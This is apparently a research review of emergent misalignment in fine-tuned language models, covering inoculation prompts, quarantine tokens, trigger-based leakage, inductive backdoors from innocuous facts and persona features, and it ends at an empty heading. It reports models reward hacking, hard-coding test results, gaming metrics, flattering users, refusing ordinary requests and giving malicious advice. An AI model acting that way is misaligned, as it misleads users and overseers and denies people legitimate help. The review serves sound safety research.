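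A low leakage rate also doesn't measure how much misalignment the cue can still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that described this habit. They report that this kind of inoculation suppressed misalignment on the standard questions when the prompt was absent, so leakage was low whether GPT-4.1 or another model had written the wrong answers. With the prompt, however, the model trained on another model's wrong answers gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the standard questions, compared with 11.6% for the model trained on GPT-4.1's own.

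### A new token with a leaky boundary

An English inoculation prompt resembles many other English prompts, which may be why the misalignment returns so easily. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by adding a new "quarantine token" to the model's vocabulary. Before any fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly in quarantine mode and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that used the token to put it in quarantine mode.

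Under the ordinary prompt "You are an AI assistant", the model's misalignment rate was 0.21 on new advice questions and 0.17 on a set of six broader tests. The same fine-tuning without the preparatory documents gave rates of 0.49 and 0.41. The documents therefore reduced the leakage, but a good deal of misalignment still leaked.

O'Brien and colleagues then changed the test prompt to "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which has the ordinary English word instead of the token. The rate on advice questions rose from 0.21 to 0.51, and the rate on the broader tests rose from 0.17 to 0.37. "Simulation mode" gave rates of 0.43 and 0.33, and "sandbox mode" gave 0.38 and 0.27. Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all these prompts had given 0.00 on the advice questions and 0.02 on the broader tests, so the words alone did not cause the rise.

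If we use "quarantine mode" as a stand-in for the cue, leakage is 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 on the advice questions and (0.17 − 0.02)/(0.37 − 0.02) = 0.43 on the broader tests. Both may be overestimates, because the real token could well produce more misalignment than the English phrase. The two figures are nearly equal, so in this model about the same proportion of misalignment leaked on distant tests as on near ones, although the rate of misalignment was lower on the distant tests.

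A model may also learn to show the trait in response to a feature that the researchers did not choose as the cue. In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its answers instead of having it copy examples. They rewarded the model both for giving dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. After training, adding formatting instructions to the test questions made the model more misaligned, even without the quarantine token. Africa and Holmes saw a similar effect when the cue was a new token with random values, used as the whole system prompt. Their Qwen model gave dangerous sports advice again when the system prompt was just the letter "z". It had apparently learned to respond to very short system prompts as well as to that token.

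Leakage is hard to interpret because removing the intended cue doesn't necessarily remove the cue that the model learned. The trait will appear to leak if the test still contains the learned cue, and will appear contained otherwise.

### Near questions and distant ones in the same model

Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated models for both the narrow behaviour they had trained and broad misalignment. When tested without the inoculation prompt, the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code, but they no longer gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Measured leakage in the same models would therefore be high on coding tasks and very low on the standard questions.

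This is probably due largely to the inoculation prompt, which described a malicious assistant and did not mention code. It explained the apparent malice but left the coding habit to be learned as usual. The result therefore doesn't show that narrow behaviours always leak more than broad ones. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' harmful-advice models, most of the harm also remained on questions from the same field after inoculation.

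*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a narrow trait with a related broad one can be misleading. Suppose an experimenter wants a model to learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. Any technique that stops training from changing answers on other subjects, such as penalising changes to the model's answers to unrelated prompts, will appear to work, even if it would also stop useful habits from spreading. The paper therefore pairs emergent misalignment with a trait that should also generalise, such as answering in French, and measures harm within the training subject separately.

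Their point also applies to measurements of leakage. Bad medical advice and broad EM differ in breadth, in distance from the training data and in how well a given inoculation prompt describes them. If one leaks more than the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

The financial and medical results suggest that leakage might depend partly on how close the test questions are to the training subject. Africa and Holmes trained three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters with a new token as the cue. They scored how dangerous the models' advice was on new questions from the training subject, averaging over several kinds of system prompt that did not ask for bad advice. On a scale of 0 to 100, financial advice scored lowest in every model, at 9, 9 and 14, while medical advice scored 16, 17 and 19. On the standard questions, however, Saxena found that financial advice leaked most and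 medical advice least. We would expect this reversal if financial advice leaked in Saxena's test partly because one of the eight questions was about money. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models, judges and training methods differ and we don't know how dangerous the advice was before training.

### Leakage by task under a new token

Africa and Holmes used the same method on four other behaviours. They trained the new token on a frozen model, using matched pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on the bad examples with that token as the system prompt, and mixed in clean examples under other prompts. Finally, they removed the token, so no user could type it. The table compares the results with those of plain fine-tuning for two of the models. Hard-coding and agreement are percentages of answers, and the other two rows are judge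 scores out of 100.

| Trained behaviour | Qwen, plain | Qwen, new token | OLMo, plain | OLMo, new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the expected test result in a program | 96.3 | 4.4 | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| Gaming a stated measure of success | 78.4 | 15.4 | 44.2 | 18.6 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8 | 27.4 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Insulting or harassing replies | 24.7 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 19.7 |

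Hard-coding almost disappeared without the token, while agreement with wrong answers hardly changed. Each of these is one behaviour, so trait breadth can't explain the difference. But the difference doesn't by itself show that sycophancy leaks because it is a value and hard-coding stays contained because it is a technical habit.

The numbers do not support that conclusion. After plain fine-tuning, hard-coding was very common and agreement much less so, and without the rates before training we can't tell how much of the agreement the training caused. Fine-tuning did not increase agreement in Gemma, so Africa and Holmes left that model out of the test. The leakage ratio means little for a behaviour that training barely changed. There is a similar problem with harassment in OLMo, which was more common after inoculation than after plain fine-tuning.

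Africa and Holmes also looked for signs of leakage inside the models. They found a direction in the original model's activations that separates reckless from safe advice. After training, they measured how far the activations had moved in this direction at the start of an answer with no system prompt. Training methods that moved them further also tended to leave the models giving dangerous advice more often. Africa and Holmes call this movement "drift", which is different from the general drift between traits that Hunter and colleagues describe.

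The correlation between movement and leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across six combinations of model and subject, all involving sports or financial advice. Each correlation compares only six training methods, so one as high as 0.49 would arise by chance about one time in six. The weaker correlations are therefore little evidence individually, although all six were positive. The pattern suggests that advice leaks when training has shifted the model's default state towards recklessness. It does not show that values shift the default state more than styles do, because Africa and Holmes did not measure the shift for a style.

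### A name, a writing style and a cipher

Some of these experiments also trained the same model on something other than misalignment, which allows a more direct comparison. In one, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions contained an unusual formatting instruction. During training, they used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

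They then gave the models the formatting instruction, with and without the inoculation prompt. With the prompt, the models said their name was Hitler almost every time, and 13% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without it, they almost never gave that name, but 6% of their answers were still misaligned. Leakage was close to zero for the name and about 0.46 for misalignment, assuming the original model would have shown neither.

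This is some of the better evidence that values leak more. The ceiling effect of broad definitions can't explain it, because misalignment was far below its ceiling. But Dubiński and colleagues left out one of their ten models because inoculation had failed to suppress the name. If that model had called itself Hitler every time, including it would have raised the average by about ten points, and the name would still have leaked less than misalignment, though by a smaller margin. The inoculation prompt also describes taking on a character, which explains a strange name better than it explains cruel advice.

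The midtraining experiment gives the opposite ranking, with styles leaking more readily than misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the harmful advice in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and as poetry. After training under the quarantine token, the models still used these styles in answers without the token, while the harmful content became less common. German and Shakespearean English transferred about as well as they did with ordinary inoculation prompting, and capitals and poetry somewhat less well. The method was meant to produce this difference between styles and misalignment, because the preparatory documents had said that bad behaviour belonged in quarantine mode and had said nothing similar about writing styles.

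In each case, the trait the cue described leaked least. The role-play prompt kept the name from leaking, the quarantine documents reduced misalignment, and the prompt about a malicious assistant kept malice, but not insecure code, from leaking. A comparison between a value and a style therefore depends heavily on which one the cue describes better.

Leakage also depends on whether the model will follow the cue before training. Riché and colleagues tested inoculation prompts on hate speech, which the original model refused to produce, and on French written in a cipher, which it could not produce. The prompts contained neither behaviour. They then replaced the prompts with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. Attaching the adapter during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards suppressed both the hate speech and the cipher.

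The cipher is a capability with no moral content, yet it leaked despite the inoculation prompt, as hate speech did. This supports the suspicion that some values appear to leak under inoculation because safety training has taught models to refuse requests to express them.

Arbitrary triggers such as Saxena's tags provide a fairer comparison because they don't describe a trait or depend on the model following an instruction. With those tags, misalignment from medical and sports advice had leakage between 0.00 and 0.14. Of the two styles that Dymkiewicz and colleagues inoculated, capitals had leakage of about 0.05 and poetry about 0.20. The methods differ too much for an exact ranking, but these figures don't suggest that misalignment leaks more than style. A direct test would train capitals and harmful advice with the same tags in the same models, then ask the same questions without the tags.

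## Do styles, facts and capabilities spread as far when they are tested as widely?

Researchers have tested several supposedly narrow traits in settings far from their training data, often while studying something else. The models and scoring methods differ too much to rank the traits precisely by how far they spread, but the results show whether they spread beyond situations like those in training.

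### Languages, capitals and tastes

When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in capitalised Spanish, both habits carried over to general chat. In a second experiment, half of the maths answers in the training data were in Spanish and half in French. On 100 random prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, so it had almost stopped using English.

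For comparison, training on insecure code made about 20% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned. The gap shows that a single behaviour can spread to distant prompts, as the objection about evaluation distance predicts. It doesn't show that a language spreads more strongly than misalignment, because every answer has to be in some language and many questions offer little opportunity for malice.

Two styles taught by the same answers can also spread to different degrees. Tan and colleagues repeated the first experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, using an inoculation prompt for one habit at a time, and tested the models with system prompts they had not seen in training. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model wrote ordinary lower-case Spanish in 100% of its answers when the inoculation prompt had covered capitals, and capitalised English in 35% when it had covered Spanish. Adding "Be concise"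 to the test prompt raised the 35% to 75%, so the measured rate also depends on the prompt's wording. Each habit is one behaviour, so trait breadth can't explain the difference between them.

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen to answer in German under an arbitrary system prompt, "You are Alice", and it then answered in German under "You are Bob" too. But if earlier training had taught the model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, the same German training left Bob's Spanish intact. Misalignment spread similarly in their insecure-code experiment, where a meaningless string in the system prompt, with no contrasting examples, failed to contain it.

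Odd tastes also spread, separately from any misalignment they cause. Tan and colleagues' dataset of unpopular preferences covered art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. They tested the trained models with eight forced choices, mostly in other areas, such as whether to holiday in Paris or Dubai and whether roses or sewage smell better. The models chose the unpopular option much more often than before, even though an inoculation prompt about malice had nearly removed their misalignment.

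Training and test were furthest apart in an experiment on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A second copy, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. An inoculation prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned to favour the word "owl" rather than to like the animal, which would mean that an extremely narrow trait spread very far from the training data.

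### Habits attached to a format

In most of these experiments, every training example showed the trait, so the data didn't teach the model when not to show it. Commercial developers instead combine many datasets, each meant to teach something different. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what models learn from such a mixture. Much of the paper concerns Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all its training data.

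One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often presents problems in LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, but almost none of its other maths data does. In that dataset, 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python algebra library. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another source without changing the mathematics, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often. It couldn't run the library, so it invented the output, and its accuracy fell. The habit persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

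A single word can cue a behaviour. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those occurrences come from one programming dataset. The model sometimes responds with code when someone uses formal vocabulary to ask about language. The behaviour has spread to a distant subject, but only when the prompt contains a feature familiar from training. Conditional misalignment follows the same pattern. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes gives malicious answers about a fishing trip.

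Murray and colleagues also looked for misplaced habits in commercial models. Their search tool writes prompts, scores the answers and writes more prompts like those that produced the worst failures. It found models writing code for people who hadn't asked for any, and refusing ordinary requests. Because the tool searches for failures, its success rate doesn't measure how often users encounter them. But the failures were repeatable. When the group reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the inappropriate behaviour usually appeared in tens of percent of answers.

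Some habits depend on exact wording. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, and also to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?". It never answered "No" to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording. A researcher who tested only one version could conclude that the model always makes this mistake or that it never does. The misalignment scores in the previous sections also varied widely between versions of the same question, so narrow traits aren't the only ones sensitive to wording.

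### A tone of voice

Capitals and Spanish are single behaviours, so we need a broader style to compare with a value of similar breadth. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide one in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 100 questions about food safety with several sets of answers. One set had the same content as the scientifically accurate answers but was written in the voice of a polished wellness magazine, with talk of wholesome food and clean versus contaminated ingredients. They trained GPT-4.1 on this set, asked it about other subjects and had a judge score each answer from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, in the manner of wellness culture).

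The score rose by 0.48 on new food-safety questions. It rose by between 0.23 and 0.55 on nine other subjects, including architecture, pet care and history, with an average of 0.40. The tone therefore kept about five sixths of its strength on subjects far from food safety. The score even rose by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and practical skills, which Graham and colleagues had intended as a control where it shouldn't change.

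The judge's scale mixes tone with belief, so some of the rise may reflect the trained voice, which would still be a style spreading. But the training also affected what the model endorsed. In a separate test, users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as stopping chemotherapy, and a judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. The score fell from 0.74 before training to 0.58 afterwards. When a user said that a 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, but the trained model sympathised. Training on accurate answers in a scientific tone instead raised the pushback score to 0.82.

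### Facts that don't turn round, and facts that go too far

The best-known evidence that facts do not spread is the reversal curse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

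These models are now old, and the experiment doesn't test distance in subject. The model failed because the order had changed, even though the question about the composer has the same subject as the training sentence and contains half of its words. The test is near the training data by one measure and far from it by another, so it is hard to place on the same scale as a test in which a model is trained on insecure code and then asked about dinner parties.

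In other cases, a fact spreads further than it should. Of the about 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data, 220 teach the model that Ai2 made it. Murray and colleagues found that the model sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models as well, but they don't report how often.

Murray and colleagues measured a related mistake more carefully. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also "corrects" true claims, for instance by denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To check that these examples were the cause, they trained models with different numbers of them. Removing the corrections reduced the false denials, as did adding examples that accepted true claims. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case.

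The mistake spread from one inventor to another, but only within a particular kind of prompt. Denials were less common when other conversation came before the question, even when that conversation contained more examples of the model correcting false claims. The model had learned to give a certain answer based more on the question's form than on its content. Askin and colleagues similarly found that the effects of harmful training usually spread further to new subjects within a task than to new tasks. If researchers test facts by changing the form of the question and values by changing its subject, facts will seem to spread less even when both follow the same pattern.

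### Old birds and a dictator's biography

Some facts have much wider effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. Bird names are not values, and the test questions had nothing to do with birds.

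The same paper introduced the dataset based on Hitler's biography, described in the previous section. Each of its 90 answers is harmless and doesn't identify him on its own, but together they fit only him. Dubiński and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1 models trained on this data without inoculation. They kept the unusual formatting instruction from the training questions and asked for the model's name 1,000 times under each system prompt.

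With no system prompt, the models said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The rate rose to 69% with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and fell to zero with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The zero is odd, because that instruction seems to invite a strange identity. Models that had seen the same instruction throughout training named Hitler almost every time they were given it. A test with one system prompt could therefore find that the biography had changed the model's identity in most conversations or in none, depending on the prompt.

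Misaligned answers to the standard questions were less common, at 11% without a system prompt, but their rate varied less with the prompt, from 3 to 19% across the system prompts that Dubiński and colleagues tried. Whether the name or the misalignment spread more depends on the prompt, since the name's rate was 31% in one condition and zero in another.

The biography spread widely when the formatting instruction was present, affecting both the model's name and its opinions on unrelated subjects. None of these effects appeared without the instruction, probably because the ordinary examples in the training data never used it.

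Dubiński and colleagues' results also weaken some evidence from the previous section. Under their first inoculation prompt, Hitler's name had almost no leakage, while misalignment had about 0.46. They trained other models with a prompt that described the data better, asking the model to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have. Without that prompt, these models never gave Hitler's name, and only 2% of their answers were misaligned. The misalignment rate reached 13% under some test prompts. If we take 13% as the rate with the cue, misalignment leakage is about 2/13, or 0.15. The name still leaked less than misalignment, but the gap was much smaller with the better-matched prompt.

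### From tax policy to everything else

Graham and colleagues asked whether training material that a company might plausibly use could suggest a political identity, much as old bird names suggest a century and Hitler's favourite composer helps to suggest a person. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning academic answers to 200 economics questions, checked that the answers stayed on the subject, and trained GPT-4.1 separately on each set. A judge then placed the models' answers on a left–right scale.

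Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model 0.26 to the right on economics questions held back from training. In ten other areas, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste, the shift was between 0.13 and 0.32, and it was larger for criminal justice and the environment than for economics. Training on the left-leaning answers shifted the model by 0.24 on economics and by 0.17 to 0.25 elsewhere. On average, shifts in the other areas were roughly 70 to 85% as large as those on economics, depending on which published average is used.

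That is close to the figure for the wellness tone, which kept about 84% of its effect. Both results come from the same paper and base model, although the scales and test subjects differ. They are consistent with the idea that a broad style can spread about as far as a political outlook. Training on the wellness tone clearly changed answers to the questions about hobbies, while the economics training barely changed them, but a question about jigsaw puzzles gives a model little opportunity to express political views.

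Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and counted extreme answers. The original model gave none, and the right-leaning economics model gave them 28% of the time. A model trained on 100 answers about musical taste, in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, gave them 51% of the time. These rates are imprecise because there were so few questions. The 95% interval for the music model runs from 23% to 80%.

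Rewriting the economics answers in ordinary chatbot language, with the same content and structure, cut the rate of extreme answers from 28% to 2%. The original dry, academic style apparently helped the opinions spread, perhaps because it suggests a particular kind of author. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on lofty praise for classical music. That model moved 0.18 to the right on new music questions but only about 0.03 elsewhere, and on the environment it moved left. A music professor who writes this way doesn't have predictable politics, so the praise implied less about other topics.

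Several checks suggest that the political shift is real but often modest. The shift also appeared when the models chose between two fixed answers, a test that needs no judge. But on an outside set of opinion-survey questions, the partisan score changed only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In Gemma 3 12B, the average distant shifts were 0.04 and 0.09, well below those in GPT-4.1. Training on deliberately balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so part of the right-leaning model's shift may come from the subject or the academic style rather than the slant.

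The training also affected choices between literal directions. Right-trained models more often chose to turn right or stir clockwise, and left-trained models preferred left and counterclockwise. Neither group changed its preference between east and west. Some of what looks like the spread of an ideology may therefore be the spread of an association with a word, as with the owls.

### Capabilities

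There is little evidence on how far capabilities spread. A good experiment would teach a model a skill it lacked, such as working in a new notation, always under the same system prompt. The researcher would then remove the prompt and test the skill on both similar problems and very different tasks where it would help. No published study seems to have done this for both a skill and a value trait.

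Among the experiments discussed here, insecure coding is the closest to a capability, although it is a bad habit rather than a skill. The models that Tan and colleagues inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without the inoculation prompt. They did so most often on problems like those in training, which mainly involved small web applications, and less often on APPS and MBPP, two general sets of programming problems. The drop may be due to the difference from the training problems, but a short function that sorts a list also has fewer places for a security hole than a web page with a login form.

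Tan and colleagues saw a sharper drop with reward hacking. Models trained on it under the same inoculation prompt still cheated on tasks like those in training, but were much less likely to write programs that worked only for the listed test cases. Both results come from inoculated models, so the prompt could have contributed to the drop.

Murray and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the wrong format can keep a model from using a capability it already has. Some of Tülu 3's training examples involve extracting information from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and answers such as "Yes" or "No". They put 1,500 logic problems into that format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers shrank by 70% on average, often to a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, another model, changed little on the same problems, so the new format hadn't simply made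 them harder. Tülu 3 could still reason, but the format made it less likely to write out its working.

In a related study, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods. They added misleading patterns to either 10% or 90% of the training examples for tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions from documents. Performance often fell when the misleading pattern was more common, but not always, and no method was best throughout. So a learned skill can come to depend on an incidental feature of its training data, though it doesn't have to.

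Training can also weaken a capability unrelated to the training topic. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on pseudoscientific answers about food, its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 16.2 percentage points. Their other models stayed within one point of the original model. The drop looks more like general damage than a trained trait spreading, and studies of how far training effects spread need to distinguish the two.

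### The narrow traits together

The table lists the main results. Some tests are on subjects far from the training data but keep its format, and others do the opposite.

| Trait trained | Breadth | Distance of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or French in maths answers | One behaviour each | General chat; new subject and task | About 60% Spanish and 40% French |
| German under "You are Alice" | One behaviour | "You are Bob" as the system prompt | German still appears |
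| Using sympy for LaTeX problems | One behaviour | Other maths problems with LaTeX added | Use of sympy rises by 50% |
| Wellness tone in food-safety answers | Several related habits | Nine subjects from architecture to history | Score rises by 0.40, against 0.48 for food safety |
| Invented facts, such as who composed a work | One fact each | Same fact with the order reversed | Models fail to answer |
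| "Ai2 made this model" | One fact | Questions about other companies' models | Sometimes gives the same answer; rate unknown |
| Hitler's biography | 90 facts | The model's name and the standard questions, with the training format kept | Name in 31% of answers; 11% misaligned |
| Right- or left-leaning economics | Many opinions on one subject | Ten other subjects | About 70 to 85% of the shift on economics |
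| Insecure code | One habit | General programming problems | Persists, but at a lower level |
| One-word answers to extraction tasks | One behaviour | Logic problems in the same format | Answers 70% shorter; accuracy down 14% |

The failure to reverse facts is the only clear case in the table of a trait failing to spread, and that test changed the form of the question rather than its subject. The table can't show how often traits usually spread, because researchers tend to publish surprising cases of spread and have little reason to report that teaching a model a new fact changed nothing else. Most facts probably have little effect on anything else.

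### Is a fact that changes a persona still a fact?

Someone who thinks that values spread further could accept these results but count them as cases of values spreading. They could argue that the biography, although its data consisted of facts, spread because it gave the model a new character, and a character is a bundle of values. They could say the same of the wellness tone, since it left the model more willing to indulge delusions.

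This view has some merit. The individual facts in the biography didn't spread to other topics. For example, the model didn't start mentioning Wagner when asked about gender roles. It gave answers that the person described might have given, and the judge counted those answers as misaligned. It makes sense to distinguish the spread of a fact from the spread of the conclusion a model draws from it.

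But classifying traits by their effects would make the claim about values impossible to refute. Any fact that spread would be counted as a value, so no experiment could show that facts spread.

Applying the same rule to emergent misalignment also undermines the original comparison. Writing insecure code is a technical habit, and it counts as evidence about values only because misaligned behaviour followed. If we classify the biography by its content, we should do the same for the code, and then both are narrow, non-value traits with distant effects. Classifying both by their effects makes both value traits, so we can't use either to compare a value with a fact.

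A practical solution is to assign each set of answers to a category before training, based only on its content, and then to measure the spread of trained and new behaviour separately after training. The bird names and the security holes are trained behaviour, while the nineteenth-century outlook and the misalignment are new. A made-up person's birthplace and Hitler's favourite composer would both count as facts, but they differ in how much they suggest about the speaker. Answers within the other categories differ in this way too. The country-music and classical-music answers both express musical tastes, but the country-music answers led to extreme opinions about unrelated subjects much more often.

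## Does anything inside the model make values spread further?

Evidence from inside a model could partly answer the objection that values are only defined and tested more broadly. If training on bad medical advice changes a component that also produces fraud and contempt for humans, these behaviours are connected within the model, not just by the definition of misalignment. To support the claim that values spread further than styles, researchers would also have to show that harmful behaviours are more closely connected than the habits that make up a style.

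### Two ways to learn the same bad advice

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only on medical questions. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, who also created the harmful-advice datasets, trained both versions to find out why ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

The general version was easy to produce. After training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. The narrow version was much harder to produce. The group mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but misalignment still spread even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When the group diluted the data enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

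The group eventually succeeded by adding a penalty to training:

$$\text{total} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence on other subjects}$$

The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the training answers. KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original chat model, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general ones. With a weaker penalty, a model could appear misaligned only on medical questions, but the general misalignment returned when the group scaled up the model's learned changes.

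They then compared the two solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, and a small and a larger set of added weights. To compare efficiency, they rescaled each solution to a range of sizes, or norms, and measured the loss on the medical training data at each. The general solution reached a lower loss, even when each solution had its own best size, and the narrow one usually needed a larger change. To compare stability, they replaced part of each learned change $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it:

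$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When training on the medical data continued without the penalty, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

The narrow solution's higher loss is not very surprising, because its training also had to satisfy a second objective. The last experiment is more informative because, without the penalty, training could have improved the fit to the medical data in many ways, and the model became generally misaligned. Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere.

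### Would capitals behave the same way?

The group's tentative explanation is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and it pays heavily for its mistakes. Suppose a general model gives every bad training answer a probability of 0.90. A narrow model gives 95% of them a probability of 0.98, but it misjudges the subject of the other 5% and gives those 0.02. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its loss is twice as large:

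$$-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11 \qquad\quad -0.95\ln 0.98 - 0.05\ln 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

A rule that applies everywhere avoids this penalty. The numbers are invented, and a good model may rarely misclassify a medical question. But even slight uncertainty about borderline questions, such as one about protein powder, would favour the general rule.

This explanation predicts that styles will spread too, because it doesn't depend on the answers being harmful. A model trained on medical answers in capital letters would also do better by using capitals everywhere than by first checking whether the question is medical. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Spanish and capitals did spread from mathematics to general chat.

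The need to recognise medical questions doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice brings other kinds of harm with it. A model could also avoid that need by giving wrong advice on every subject, without praising dictators. Soligo and Turner's group suspects that models form a broad concept of misalignment during their initial training, and that fine-tuning can then reach this concept with a small change. In support of this, the general solution moved the model's word probabilities about twice as far from the original as the narrow one did, even on medical questions.

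When the group first presented this comparison, they had run it only for bad medical advice, and they hoped to extend it to other kinds of unexpected generalisation. Running it on a style would be the most direct test of whether values have an internal advantage. A researcher could put the correct medical answers in capitals, train one model normally and another with the penalty, and repeat the measurements of loss and stability. If the general solution had a similar advantage for capitals, that advantage would have little to do with values. If the advantage were much larger for bad medical advice, the choice of test questions could not explain the difference, because the measurements use only the training data.

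### Personas

The most developed explanation of how different harms are connected is that fine-tuning changes which character the model portrays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. Each new example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who inserts security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person in other ways.

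The reasoning resembles updating the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{honest})}$$

If the odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as an honest one to write each insecure program, three independent examples make the odds even. An inoculation prompt that requests insecure code lowers that ratio from ten to nearly one, because an honest assistant would also comply. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the comparison shows why the same answers can have different effects in different contexts.

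The account also gives values a limited advantage. Harmful advice reveals a lot about the person giving it, while kind and cruel people are about equally likely to write in capitals. We would therefore expect training on harmful advice to produce more new behaviours than training on capitals. But the account attributes this difference to how much an answer reveals about its author, not to whether it expresses a value. Marks and colleagues explain the result with old bird names in the same way, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

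Personas can also carry styles. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories about characters with different marker behaviours. One character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. The model generally showed that character's marker behaviour more often as the system prompt brought out more of these features.

To look for the characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

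Most of the other nine features in their final list concern a tone or genre, such as sarcastic advice, satire, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. The features also have different effects. The toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. The internal features behind misalignment therefore seem to include many that we would normally call stylistic.

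Another language model, instructed to be harmful, usually writes the training answers, so the persona might already be in those answers. Wang and colleagues found misalignment without such answers when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for its own bad answers. The only training signal was a score, but the model's written reasoning still sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

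Chen and colleagues represent traits such as evil and sycophancy as "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the model's activations produces the trait, and both prompts and fine-tuning can shift activations along it. The same method could presumably produce a vector for a playful tone, so finding one for evil isn't evidence that values are special.

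Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also point out a possible bias in the evidence from inside models. If the features a model keeps from its initial training are easier to interpret than those it develops later, researchers will tend to find the ones that fit the persona account.

### Fine-tuning and an evil prompt

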